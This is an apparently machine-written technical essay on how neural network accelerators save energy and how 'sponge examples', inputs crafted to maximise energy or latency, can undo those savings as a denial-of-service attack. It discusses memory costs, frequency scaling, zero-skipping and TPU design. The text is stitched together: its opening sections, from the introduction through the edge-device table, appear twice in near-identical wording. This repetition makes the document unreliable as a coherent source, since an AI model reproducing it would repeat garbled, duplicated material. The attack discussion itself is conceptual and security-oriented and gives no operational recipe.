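# Energy-saving design in neural network accelerators as a target for denial-of-service attacks

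## How neural network inference uses energy and how it can be denied

A neural network is a very long series of simple calculations. Training fixes the numbers inside it, called weights. Running the trained network on new inputs, for example to label a photograph or answer a question, is called inference. It usually happens on an accelerator, a chip built or adapted for neural network arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU), one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), or the neural processor (NPU) in a phone.

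Inference uses a lot of electricity, and chip designers have become good at reducing this, largely by making chips that do less work when the input allows it, as most inputs do. Whoever supplies the input can therefore affect how much energy is saved. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "sponge example" for an input crafted to make a model use as much energy or time as possible, and advised hardware designers to plan for the worst input instead of the average one. Engineers still disagree about that advice, because planning for the worst is expensive and it is unclear how much of the damage shown in the laboratory would occur in working systems.

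### Arithmetic is cheap and fetching is not

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulates, in which the chip multiplies an input value by a weight and adds the product to a running total. For language models small enough to run on a phone, *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports 3 to 10 billion floating-point operations per token (a word or piece of a word). These models can also read 1 to 3 gigabytes from main memory per token.

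That second figure matters more for energy. The weights do not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so they sit in separate memory chips (DRAM) and travel over wires each time the processor needs them. To send a bit, the circuit has to charge the wire. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, give the energy required as half the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage, and capacitance grows with length. Moving a number across a circuit board therefore takes far more energy than moving it between neighbouring circuits.

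Shumailov and colleagues estimated a chip's energy use with a simulator that counts operations and memory accesses and adds up the energy they take. For chips of the 45-nanometre generation, they used 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a floating-point multiplication and 1,950 picojoules for reading one 32-bit number from DRAM, about 527 times as much. At these values, a chip that fetched a new number from DRAM for every multiplication would use more than 99% of its energy on fetching.

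The simulator's energy figure for a memory access is probably too high by a factor of about two. It is based on measurements by the chip designer Mark Horowitz, which Lee and Bruck report as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit access. The simulator uses the midpoint of that range for a 32-bit access. Horowitz's own slides give about 1,000 picojoules for a 32-bit word, which lowers the ratio to about 270.

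Newer chips have changed the energy used by both arithmetic and memory access. Lee and Bruck report that at 7 nanometres a 32-bit floating-point operation takes 1.31 picojoules, while a 64-bit access still takes around 1,300 from ordinary DRAM and 250 to 450 from the stacked memory beside datacentre chips. If fetching a 32-bit number takes half as much, each fetch uses as much energy as roughly 500 operations with ordinary memory and 100 to 170 with stacked memory. The simulator's constants are old, and one of them is doubtful, but the conclusion drawn from them still holds.

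Memory access does not always use more energy than arithmetic, because a chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, describes how Google's TPUs pass data through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, using each fetched value in more than a hundred operations. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites 65-nanometre measurements in which one DRAM access uses about as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulates. At that ratio, arithmetic uses more energy than DRAM access once each fetched number is used in more than 200 multiply-accumulates.

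Language models fall well short of that when they generate text. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) separates inference into two phases. During *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the multipliers busy. During *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. At the low end of the phone figures above, and with the simulator's energy figures, three billion operations use 0.011 joules, while one gigabyte of memory traffic uses 0.49 joules, about 44 times as much. The absolute numbers come from an old generation of chips, but the ratio explains why an input that draws out a longer answer wastes energy so effectively.

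### The energy equation

The energy of a task is the power the chip draws multiplied by the time it runs:

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

Static power is what leaks through the transistors even when they do nothing useful. Dynamic power is the cost of switching them:

P_dynamic = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the activity (the share of the circuitry that is switching), C is the circuitry's capacitance, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency.

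An attacker who controls only the input cannot change the capacitance, which is fixed in manufacturing, or the voltage, which the chip's power management sets. Shumailov and colleagues identify four terms that such an attacker can influence. An input can directly raise the activity, for example by leaving fewer zeros for the chip to skip, and the time, by making the network run more steps. It can affect frequency and temperature only indirectly, through the hardware's response to load and heat.

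The formula assumes steady power. When power varies, energy is power summed over the run, and the sum should include every chip reserved for the job. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) counts GPUs that are waiting for others to finish, since they draw power too.

Four quantities are easy to confuse here. Power is a rate, in joules per second, or watts. Energy is the total, in joules. Latency is how long one request takes, and throughput is how much work the machine completes per second. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran the same small language model on a laptop GPU and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an add-on NPU. From their power and throughput figures one can work out the cost of writing a 500-token answer:

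| | Laptop GPU | Small board with NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 34.1 W | 1.87 W |
| Throughput | 131.7 tokens/s | 6.9 tokens/s |
| Latency, 500 tokens | 3.8 s | 72 s |
| Energy, 500 tokens | 130 J | 135 J |

The laptop draws eighteen times as much power as the small board but uses slightly less energy because it finishes nineteen times sooner. The paper gives a higher figure for the laptop, 297 millijoules per token, apparently because it includes the time spent reading the prompt. I would not rank the two chips on this evidence, because the paper also lists an idle draw of about 3.5 W for the small board, so the 1.87 W measured under load probably doesn't include all of the board's power draw.

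## How neural network inference uses energy and how it can be denied

A neural network computes its output through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers used in those operations. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs, for example to label a photograph or answer a question. It usually happens on an accelerator, a chip built or adapted for neural network arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU), one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), or the neural processor (NPU) in a phone.

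Inference uses a lot of electricity. Much of the energy that chip designers have saved comes from doing less work when an input allows it, as most inputs do. Whoever supplies the input can therefore reduce the saving. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gave the name "sponge example" to an input crafted to make a model use as much energy or time as possible, and advised hardware designers to plan for the worst input instead of the average one. Engineers still disagree about that advice, because planning for the worst input is expensive and it is unclear how much of the damage seen in the laboratory would occur in working systems.

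### Arithmetic is cheap and fetching is not

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies an input value by a weight and adds the product to a running total. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that language models small enough to run on a phone need 3 to 10 billion floating-point operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). These models also read as much as 1 to 3 gigabytes from main memory per token.

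The memory traffic matters more for energy. The weights do not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so they sit in separate memory chips (DRAM) and travel over wires each time the processor needs them. To send a bit, the circuit charges the wire. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) gives the energy required as half the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance grows with length, so moving a number across a circuit board takes far more energy than moving it between neighbouring circuits.

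Shumailov and colleagues used a simulator that counts a chip's operations and memory accesses and adds up the energy they use. For chips of the 45-nanometre generation, they assumed that a floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that reading one 32-bit number from DRAM uses 1,950 picojoules, about 527 times as much. With these figures, a chip that read a new number from DRAM for every multiplication would use more than 99% of its energy on those reads.

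The simulator's energy figure for memory access is probably too high by a factor of about two. It is based on measurements by the chip designer Mark Horowitz, which Lee and Bruck report as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit access. The simulator uses the midpoint of that range for 32 bits. Horowitz's own slides give about 1,000 picojoules for a 32-bit word, which lowers the ratio to about 270.

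Newer chips use different amounts of energy for arithmetic and memory access. Lee and Bruck report that at 7 nanometres a 32-bit floating-point operation uses 1.31 picojoules, while a 64-bit access to ordinary DRAM still uses around 1,300. The same access to the stacked memory beside datacentre chips uses 250 to 450. If fetching a 32-bit number takes half as much energy, one fetch uses as much as roughly 500 operations with ordinary memory and 100 to 170 with stacked memory. The simulator's constants are old and one of them is doubtful, but fetching a number still uses far more energy than computing with it.

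Memory access does not always use the most energy, because a chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, describes how Google's TPUs pass data through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers and reuse fetched data more than a hundred times. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites 65-nanometre measurements in which one DRAM access uses about as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulates, so arithmetic uses more energy than DRAM access once each fetched number takes part in more than 200 of them.

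Language models fall well short of that when they generate text. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) separates two phases. During *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the multipliers busy. During *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights, so memory limits the speed. Using the low end of the phone figures above and the simulator's energy figures, three billion operations use 0.011 joules, while one gigabyte of memory traffic uses 0.49 joules, about 44 times as much. The absolute numbers come from an old generation of chips, but the ratio explains why inputs that draw out a longer answer waste energy so effectively.

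### The energy equation

The energy of a task is the power the chip draws multiplied by the time it runs:

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

Static power is what leaks through the transistors even when they do nothing useful. Dynamic power is the cost of switching them:

P_dynamic = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the activity (the share of the circuitry that is switching), C is the circuitry's capacitance, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency.

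An attacker who controls only the input cannot change the chip's capacitance, which is fixed at manufacture, or its voltage, which the chip's power management sets. Shumailov and colleagues identify four factors in energy use that such an attacker can influence. An input can directly increase activity, for example by leaving fewer zeros for the chip to skip, and running time, by making the network run more steps. It affects frequency and temperature only indirectly, through the hardware's response to load and heat.

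The formula assumes steady power. When power varies, energy is power integrated over the run, and the total should include every chip the job occupies. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) counts GPUs that are waiting for others to finish, since they draw power too.

Four quantities are easy to confuse here. Power is a rate, in joules per second, or watts. Energy is the total, in joules. Latency is how long one request takes, and throughput is how much work the machine completes per second. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran the same small language model on a laptop GPU and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an add-on NPU. From their power and throughput figures one can work out the cost of writing a 500-token answer:

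| | Laptop GPU | Small board with NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 34.1 W | 1.87 W |
| Throughput | 131.7 tokens/s | 6.9 tokens/s |
| Latency, 500 tokens | 3.8 s | 72 s |
| Energy, 500 tokens | 130 J | 135 J |

The laptop draws eighteen times as much power as the small board but uses slightly less energy, because it finishes nineteen times faster. Tummalapalli and colleagues report a higher figure for the laptop, 297 millijoules per token, apparently because they include the time spent reading the prompt. The table can't be used to rank the two chips. The same paper lists an idle draw of about 3.5 W for the small board, so the 1.87 W figure under load probably excludes some of the board's power use.

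With a single user, latency and throughput measure nearly the same thing. But a server that processes many requests in one batch can have excellent throughput while each user waits longer than they would alone.

### Slower clocks and hot chips

Most modern chips change their clock speed and voltage with load, which is called frequency scaling. Because voltage can fall roughly in proportion to frequency, dynamic power scales with roughly the cube of the clock speed (*GreenLLM*, 2025). Halving the clock speed therefore cuts dynamic power to about an eighth. Even if the task then takes twice as long, it uses only about a quarter of the dynamic energy.

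Lowering the clock speed reduces dynamic energy but makes the task take longer, and the chip draws static power throughout. Energy plotted against clock speed is therefore U-shaped. On a datacentre GPU with a top clock of 1.41 GHz, *GreenLLM* measured the lowest energy use for processing prompts at around 1 GHz. Energy use rose above about 1.2 GHz and was far higher at 400 MHz and below.

In practice, chips do not always run near the bottom of the curve. On a phone, control software called a governor raises or lowers each component's clock speed according to how busy that component is. *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (Zhang, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard governors on Google's Pixel phones with fixed clock settings. For one small language model, with a 128-token prompt and a 256-token answer, inference took 115 seconds under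 the governors and 42.5 seconds at the best fixed setting, using the same energy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to governors that work independently. The processor slows because the GPU is doing most of the work, the GPU then sits idle waiting for the processor, and its governor slows it as well.

Chips also lower their clock automatically when they get too hot, which is called thermal throttling. Phones overheat quickly because they have no fans. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' tests, an iPhone 16 Pro lost roughly 40% of its peak throughput within three consecutive answers. In a stress test in *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone's NPU running at its default top clock produced 690 tokens in 40 seconds before the phone hit its temperature threshold. At a lower clock, it ran for 165 seconds and produced 1,784 tokens.

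Throttling protects the chip but only sometimes saves energy. For example, a chip that draws 10 W of static and 20 W of dynamic power for a 10-second task uses 300 joules. If throttling halves the clock, the task takes 20 seconds. If the voltage also halves, dynamic power falls to 2.5 W and the total falls to 250 joules. If the voltage is already at its minimum, dynamic power falls only to 10 W and the total rises to 400 joules. Shumailov and colleagues found in their GPU experiments that throttling raised the net energy of a task. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) makes the same point about phones, especially in long sessions, when heat builds up in the casing. Throttling is therefore a poor safeguard against an attacker who wants to drain a battery, and because it always slows the task, it helps one who wants to cause a delay.

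### Two places where the budget runs out

Edge devices, such as phones, sensors, drones and car computers, run models locally on limited power, so each is constrained by its own physical limits. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' laptop test, twenty answers of 1,789 tokens each used 12% of the battery. Other edge devices have to meet deadlines. A camera system that normally processes a frame in 60 milliseconds and must finish within 100 has 40 milliseconds of slack, or spare time. An input that increases processing time by half, to 90 milliseconds, still meets the deadline, but one that doubles it to 120 makes the system late.

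Datacentre accelerators have mains power and powerful cooling, but many users share them. Ma and Patterson note that a large model needs several chips working together, that users expect a response within seconds, and that the whole operation has to fit within the building's power and space. While it runs, each request also occupies memory in the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the combined length of the prompt and answer. An unusually heavy request therefore also delays other users, who have to wait for the chips and memory it is using.

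### Denial of service without a flood

Security researchers classify attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes a system give wrong answers. A denial-of-service attack damages availability, which is timely and reliable access to the system. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that an attack on a model's running time often leaves its answer unchanged, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy may not detect it.

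In a flood, the familiar form of denial of service, the attacker sends so many requests that the network connection or the server fails. The defender limits how many requests each sender may make, filters the traffic, or buys more capacity. Gu and colleagues contrast this with a single well-formed request of ordinary size that causes an extraordinary amount of computation inside the model. Ordinary software has had the same problem, for example with inputs chosen to put every entry of a lookup table into one slot, which makes each search slow. An attacker who is limited to ten requests a minute, but can make each one require thirty times the usual computation, imposes the load of three hundred ordinary requests a minute.

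A request's length is a poor guide to how much computation it requires, even without an attack. Tummalapalli and colleagues gave the same 258-token prompt to the same model on four devices, each with its own software, and the answers ranged from 564 to 1,789 tokens. A filter that counts requests or measures their length would treat all four alike.

The *energy gap* is the difference between the energy a model uses on typical inputs and the most it can use on an input of the same size. Shumailov and colleagues fix the number of characters or pixels, because longer documents are already known to take more energy to process, and keep every value within its permitted range. Nobody knows which input uses the most energy on a large network, however. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively established. Most experiments report only the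 highest energy use found by a search, so a measured gap is a lower bound for the model and chip in question.

The gap is commonly reported as a ratio, the *amplification factor*. Gu and colleagues define it as

AF = M(attack input) / median of M(comparable ordinary inputs)

where M may be work, time or energy. It matters which. In Shumailov and colleagues' measurements on language models the energy factor was 1.15 to 1.62 times the time factor, and extra work need not lengthen a run in proportion if memory was already holding the chip back. The denominator needs watching too. An input that takes a task from 1 millisecond to 50 has a time factor of 50 and may bother nobody. In the camera system above, a factor of 2 was enough.

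An attack's effectiveness also depends on what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which inputs will take the most time or energy to process. A *black-box* attacker lacks the parameters and must find these inputs by sending queries and measuring the response, for which timing alone is enough. Shumailov and colleagues evolved such inputs by keeping those that took longest or used most energy, though they assumed the attacker could send unlimited queries. They also considered a blind attacker, who can neither see nor measure the model and must reuse inputs found on another one. Those inputs still increased the time or energy the new target used, but by much less than inputs made for it.

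## The case for designing accelerators around typical inputs

A company that runs a neural network for the public pays for the total energy its requests use. Suppose 99 requests in every hundred use 1 joule each and the remaining one uses 30. The average is 1.29 joules. Halving the energy of the ordinary requests lowers the average to about 0.80 joules, while halving the energy of the rare one lowers it only to 1.14. An engineer with time for one improvement should therefore work on the ordinary requests. This assumes high-energy requests stay rare. If someone sends enough of them to make up a tenth of the traffic, the average rises to 3.9 joules.

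### Operations per watt and cost per query

In 2013, Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its datacentres would have to double to keep up, which would be very expensive with conventional processors. This forecast led the company to build its first TPU, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The engineers aimed for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU and designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

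Cost here means total cost of ownership, which in Jouppi's 2025 talk includes the power a chip uses over its lifetime. Google does not publish what it pays for chips, so the 2017 paper uses performance per watt instead, on the grounds that power and total cost are correlated. Excluding the host computer's power, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as a server processor of the same period and 25 to 29 times as much as Nvidia's K80 GPU. These figures are averages over six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work, so they measure efficiency on typical requests from Google's users.

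Power has since become a tighter limit. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, describes both power and chip supply as binding constraints on datacentres. A datacentre with a fixed power supply can answer more queries only if each one uses less energy. Google claims that its 2026 chips do up to twice as much work per watt as the previous generation, and that the inference version can serve nearly twice as many customers for the same money. These are Google's figures for its own product, but they show that it competes on energy efficiency and cost.

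Heat is a limit too, because nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat. A 2021 paper on an earlier inference TPU lists the need for air cooling among the lessons of Google's first years with these chips (abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Evolution of Google's TPUv4i*). Google now uses liquid cooling because air can't carry away enough heat from its latest chips. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by Google's engineers, adds that chips wear out roughly twice as fast for every 10 to 15 °C rise in temperature. Using less power on ordinary work therefore also makes hardware last longer.

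Shumailov and colleagues point out that providers can charge a fixed price per query because they have carefully modelled the average efficiency of their hardware. An attacker can therefore send a query that uses unusually large amounts of energy at the normal price, and the provider pays for the extra energy.

Benchmarks reinforce the practice of designing around typical inputs. In MLPerf Inference, the industry's main comparison of inference hardware, run by the MLCommons consortium, companies that enter the standard division run the same models on the same fixed datasets, such as a public collection of labelled photographs. They can also submit the power their systems draw during the test. Saving energy on ordinary photographs improves a chip's result, and giving up some of that saving to limit energy use on unusual inputs would worsen it. The benchmark's server test does penalise slow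 answers, since requests arrive at random intervals and a result counts only if nearly all of them finish within a time limit. But the delays come from ordinary inputs that happen to arrive close together, not from inputs chosen to take more time or energy.

Even without an attacker, results depend heavily on what testers treat as typical. Jouppi and colleagues measured 360,000 inferences per second on one small network and 4,700 on a large one, a 75-fold difference on the same chip. They also complain that all nine papers on neural network hardware at a leading 2016 conference studied convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images and made up only about 5% of the work in Google's datacentres.

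### Which savings an input can undo

Some energy-saving techniques skip work that engineers chose in advance to omit. Others adapt while the chip runs, depending on the values being processed or how busy the chip is. An input can affect only the second kind.

| Technique | What it saves | When the decision happens | Can an input undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Energy per operation, and bits per number | Before deployment | No |
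| Pruned weights | Multiplications by weights set to zero | Before deployment | No |
| Zero-skipping on activations | Multiplications by zero, and the weight reads that go with them | During each run | Yes, by leaving fewer zeros |
| Compressed traffic of activations | Bits sent to and from memory | During each run | Yes, by leaving fewer zeros |
| Frequency scaling | Dynamic power when a fast clock would be wasted | During each run | Yes, by keeping the chip busy |

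Networks that stop early on easy inputs, or write answers of varying length, also save energy in a way that an input can undo.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Numbers stored in fewer bits take less energy to multiply and move. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that 8-bit integer multiplication can use a sixth of the energy of its 16-bit floating-point equivalent, and addition a thirteenth. Google's newest chips support floating-point numbers as small as 4 bits. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that this doubles the throughput of the matrix multiplier and reduces the energy spent on moving data. Engineers choose the number format before deployment, so low precision saves energy on the most demanding inputs as well as on typical ones.

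Many weights in a trained network are so small that engineers can set them to zero with little loss of accuracy. Hsieh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *FPGA Co-Design for Efficient N:M Sparse and Quantized Model Inference*, keep the two largest weights in every group of four, set the other two to zero, and store the remaining weights as 4-bit integers. They do this once, before deployment. They also describe an accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Each of its processing units checks whether the incoming weight is zero and, if so, skips the multiplication.

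The circuit skips half the multiplications whatever the input is. It still loads the zeros in the stored matrix and passes them from one unit to the next, though, so the design as described should save arithmetic energy but little time or memory traffic.

Hsieh and colleagues report no speed results for the FPGA and leave its power and energy to future work. They measured speedups on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a GPU with built-in support for the same two-in-four pattern. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a batch of 512 inputs, pruning cut the multiplication time from 0.36 to 0.21 milliseconds, making it 1.71 times faster. Converting the 4-bit weights back to floating-point numbers took another 0.3 milliseconds with or without pruning, so conversion and multiplication together became only 1.29 times faster. With a single input, the pruned version was slower, at 0.18 milliseconds against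 0.11, because handling the pattern of zeros took longer than the skipped multiplications would have. An edge device that handles one input at a time might therefore gain nothing from this form of pruning.

Pruning is the technique that designers and security engineers have the least reason to disagree about, because an input can't restore a deleted weight. Only someone who can change the model could do that.

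Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative activations (the network's intermediate values) into zero. The share of activations that are zero is called activation sparsity. Multiplying a weight by zero adds nothing to the result, so a chip can skip the multiplication and may not need to fetch the weight. Jouppi and colleagues describe Cnvlutin, a 2016 research design that skips these multiplications. Activations were zero 44% of the time, and skipping them made the design 1.4 times faster on average.

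If ρ is the share of activations that are zero, the most that skipping can achieve is

speedup = 1 / (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 44%, the largest possible improvement is a factor of 1.8, so Cnvlutin got about half of the possible gain. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to raise ρ by placing a gate before each layer of a language model that sets every activation between −Δ and +Δ to zero. Training adjusts the threshold Δ separately for each group of weights and penalizes nonzero activations. The resulting model needs up to 76% fewer multiply-accumulates, and its answers are nearly as good as before.

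The model is meant for Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip whose circuits do work only when a non-zero value arrives. Richter and colleagues project that sparsity makes text generation 5.4 times faster than in the same model without gates and cuts its energy use by the same factor. For reading the prompt, the factor is 3.5. They calculated the effect of the gates from measurements of the ungated model on the chip, so nobody has measured the 5.4 directly. That figure is higher than the 4.2 that the formula gives for 76% sparsity, apparently because their calculation includes traffic between cores and chips, which carries only non-zero values.

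The formula also gives a rough limit on what an attacker could gain, and this limit is higher when the optimisation saves more work on typical inputs. An input that left no zeros would need 1.8 times the usual multiplications on a network with 44% typical sparsity, and 4.2 times on one with 76%.

On a chip that skips zeros, an input with no zeros uses about as much energy as every input would use on a chip without zero-skipping, plus a little for checking. Removing the feature would therefore raise the energy use of typical inputs while barely reducing that of the worst ones. This is a convincing argument for zero-skipping when the only concern is total energy use. It is weaker when the system has been designed to rely on the saving, for example with a smaller battery or more users on each server.

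Attacks may have little energy saving to undo on GPUs. Richter and colleagues explain that GPU threads run in lockstep, so a thread that skips a multiplication usually waits for the others. GPU memory also works best when reading long continuous stretches of data, and skipping leaves scattered gaps.

Moving data uses so much energy that some chips compress activations before sending them to memory. Eyeriss, another 2016 research design that Jouppi and colleagues discuss, replaces each run of zeros with its length. A hypothetical chip of this type might use 8 bits for each non-zero activation and 4 more to record how many zeros came before it. If 44% of the activations are zero, it sends an average of 6.7 bits per activation, 16% less than the 8 it would send without compression. If none are zero, it sends 12 bits, 50% more than without compression. A chip can avoid the extra traffic by turning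 compression off when it doesn't help, but an input with few zeros still removes the saving.

**Frequency scaling.** Zhang, Dash and colleagues found that a phone's separate governors can work against each other. *SparseDVFS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, by setting the processor, GPU and memory clocks together, based on how many zeros each part of the network contains. A fast GPU clock helps a layer full of arithmetic but not one that spends its time waiting for memory, so the GPU can slow down for the second kind with little loss of speed.

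Changing the clock speed usually takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, while a whole inference takes 60 to 100, so the software groups neighbouring operations into blocks long enough to justify a change. It groups the 105 operations of ResNet-101, an image network, into 16 blocks. It also requests each change before the previous block finishes, which cuts the total switching delay on that network from 10.8 milliseconds to 1.5.

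Across four image networks, the system used 78% less energy on average than the Jetson's default governors and took about 13% longer than the fastest fixed clock settings. The abstract presents the 78% as a gain over state-of-the-art solutions, which is misleading because running everything at top speed already used 47% less energy than the default by finishing the work sooner. Compared with top speed, the saving is 59%. Even this seems too high given the paper's other figures. The system drew 7 to 10 watts, compared with 15 at top speed, and ran 13% longer, which implies a saving of 25 to 47%.

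An input can probably undo part of this saving. Across about 50,000 ordinary photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that often at least half of the activations in the ResNet networks were zero, and that the share varied by photograph. An image that produced fewer zeros would need faster clocks. If the software detected this, the device would keep its speed but use more energy. If the software relied on an earlier profile, the device would run too slowly and might miss a deadline. Energy use is capped at roughly that of running at top speed throughout, which is about 2.4 times the system's typical energy based on the paper's percentages, or 1.3 to 1.9 times based on its power figures. The actual increase could be much smaller, because layers that wait for memory gain little from a fast GPU clock whatever the input. The experiments vary how the clocks work together but never remove the information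 about zeros, so they don't show how much of the saving comes from it.

### Did the TPU's designers optimise the average?

Shumailov and colleagues write that GPU and TPU designers have so far focused on average-case performance. The original TPU's designers described nearly the opposite aim for its running time.

Google's applications served people who were waiting for a response, so their developers set strict time limits. One application needed 99% of its requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. Ordinary processors and GPUs have many features that make them faster on average but not reliably so, such as keeping recently used data close by and guessing which instruction comes next. Jouppi and colleagues left these features out of the TPU, which carries out its operations in a fixed, repeatable order. They argue that this deterministic execution suits a limit on the slowest requests better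 than features that help the average.

In the application with the 7-millisecond limit, the server processor and the K80 had to keep their batches down to 16 requests, because larger batches take longer to finish. This left them at 42% and 37% of the throughput they could reach with no time limit. The TPU could handle 200 requests at a time and reached 80% of its own unlimited throughput.

The original TPU also had no circuits for skipping zeros, so its timing should have been the same for any two inputs of the same size, including one designed to maximize the chip's work. This was a side effect of leaving out support for sparsity to deploy the chip sooner. The engineers wrote that sparsity would have high priority in future designs.

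The TPU's power consumption was similarly flat, again because the engineers had no time to add energy-saving features. At 10% of its maximum load on a convolutional network, the TPU drew 88% of its full power, while the K80 drew 66% and the server processor 56%. The engineers considered this a weakness, since a chip that is mostly idle should use little electricity. But it also meant that an attacker had little to gain, because raising the load from 10% to 100% would increase the TPU's power by about 14%, compared with 52% for the K80 and 79% for the server processor.

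So the charge is wrong about the original TPU's running time, but its more general point holds. A 99th-percentile limit still allows one request in a hundred to exceed it, and the designers measured it on the requests that people normally sent, so it gives no assurance about inputs that someone has searched for to exceed the limit. Cost and electricity use were averages from the start.

Later TPUs are designed partly around the slowest requests and partly around typical ones. TPU 8i, the 2026 inference version, has a network that carries data between any two of 1,024 chips in at most 7 steps, down from 16 in the previous layout. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests. But Vahdat says Google sized the chip's fast internal memory, 384 megabytes, to fit the KV cache of reasoning models in production use. A request that needs more room has to use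 the slower memory beside the chip. The new TPUs also adjust their power to demand, which the original barely did, so an attacker who keeps them busy can remove a larger energy saving.

Nine years after the promise to give sparsity high priority, TPUs contain a unit called SparseCore, but it looks up scattered entries in large tables rather than skipping zero activations. TPU 8t, the training version, keeps SparseCore, but in TPU 8i Google has replaced it with a unit that combines results from different cores. Gupta and Mugazambi do not list zero-skipping on activations among the features of either chip.

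Since the Ampere generation, Nvidia's GPUs have supported pruning that sets two of every four weights to zero. Their main hardware support for zeros therefore depends on the weights, which inputs cannot change. GPU clock speeds still vary with load, and GPUs also have the features for improving average speed that the TPU left out.

A few companies market processors for their predictable timing. The best known is Groq, whose compiler works out the timing of every operation before the program starts. This takes the TPU's original argument further, but it makes only the time per step predictable, and a language model still needs about ten times as many steps to write an answer ten times as long.

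### The price of preparing for the worst

Jouppi and colleagues conclude from the TPU that a huge, cheap resource can be worth having even if most of it is idle. Only 23% of the chip's multiplying capacity did useful work on average across the six networks, yet the chip was still far cheaper to run than its rivals. For arithmetic circuits, this is evidence against designers' common objection that hardware sized for the rarest input would be wasteful because it would stand idle the rest of the time.

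Google's engineers now worry more about idle circuits, because unused silicon takes up area and part of the power budget. In a talk that ServeTheHome reported, they give this as one reason to build separate chips for training and inference. This concern is compatible with the original TPU's design. Its multipliers took up about a quarter of the chip's area, so having too many of them wasn't a great loss, whereas leaving power, cooling and memory idle is more wasteful.

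Google gave up peak performance on its K80 GPUs when it planned power and cooling for the worst sustained load. The K80's Boost mode raised its clock from 560 to as much as 875 megahertz. An Intel processor of the time could speed up briefly and slow down before it got hot, but the K80's software kept Boost on for at least hundreds of milliseconds. Google would therefore have had to supply power and cooling as if every K80 were always in Boost. That would have meant fewer cards in each server, so Google turned the mode off. On one application, Boost increased speed 1.4-fold and power 1.3-fold.

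Building a power supply for the worst case costs more than building one for typical use. Jouppi and colleagues distinguish between electricity, which a company pays for according to average use, and power capacity, which it has to build for the maximum. Their server with four TPUs had a rated maximum of 861 watts but drew 384 when busy. One megawatt could feed about 1,160 of these servers at the rated maximum, or about 2,600 at the measured draw. The K80 server had a rated maximum of 1,838 watts and drew 991, so one megawatt could feed about 540 at the maximum or 1,010 at the measured draw. A company that plans for the maximum can therefore run roughly half as many machines on the same power capacity as one that plans for the measured draw. Many operators install more machines than the supply could feed if all of them ran at full load, which is called power oversubscription.

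The largest estimate concerns memory. A language model server can process many requests at once only if their KV caches fit in its memory together. A server with room for 64,000 tokens can handle 8 requests at a time if it reserves 8,000 tokens for each in case it turns out to be long. If most requests need only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, it could have handled 32 to 64. Researchers working on token-budget routing, which sends short and long requests to separate groups of servers, estimate that sizing every server for the longest request reduces the number of requests each can handle at once by a factor of 4 to 8.

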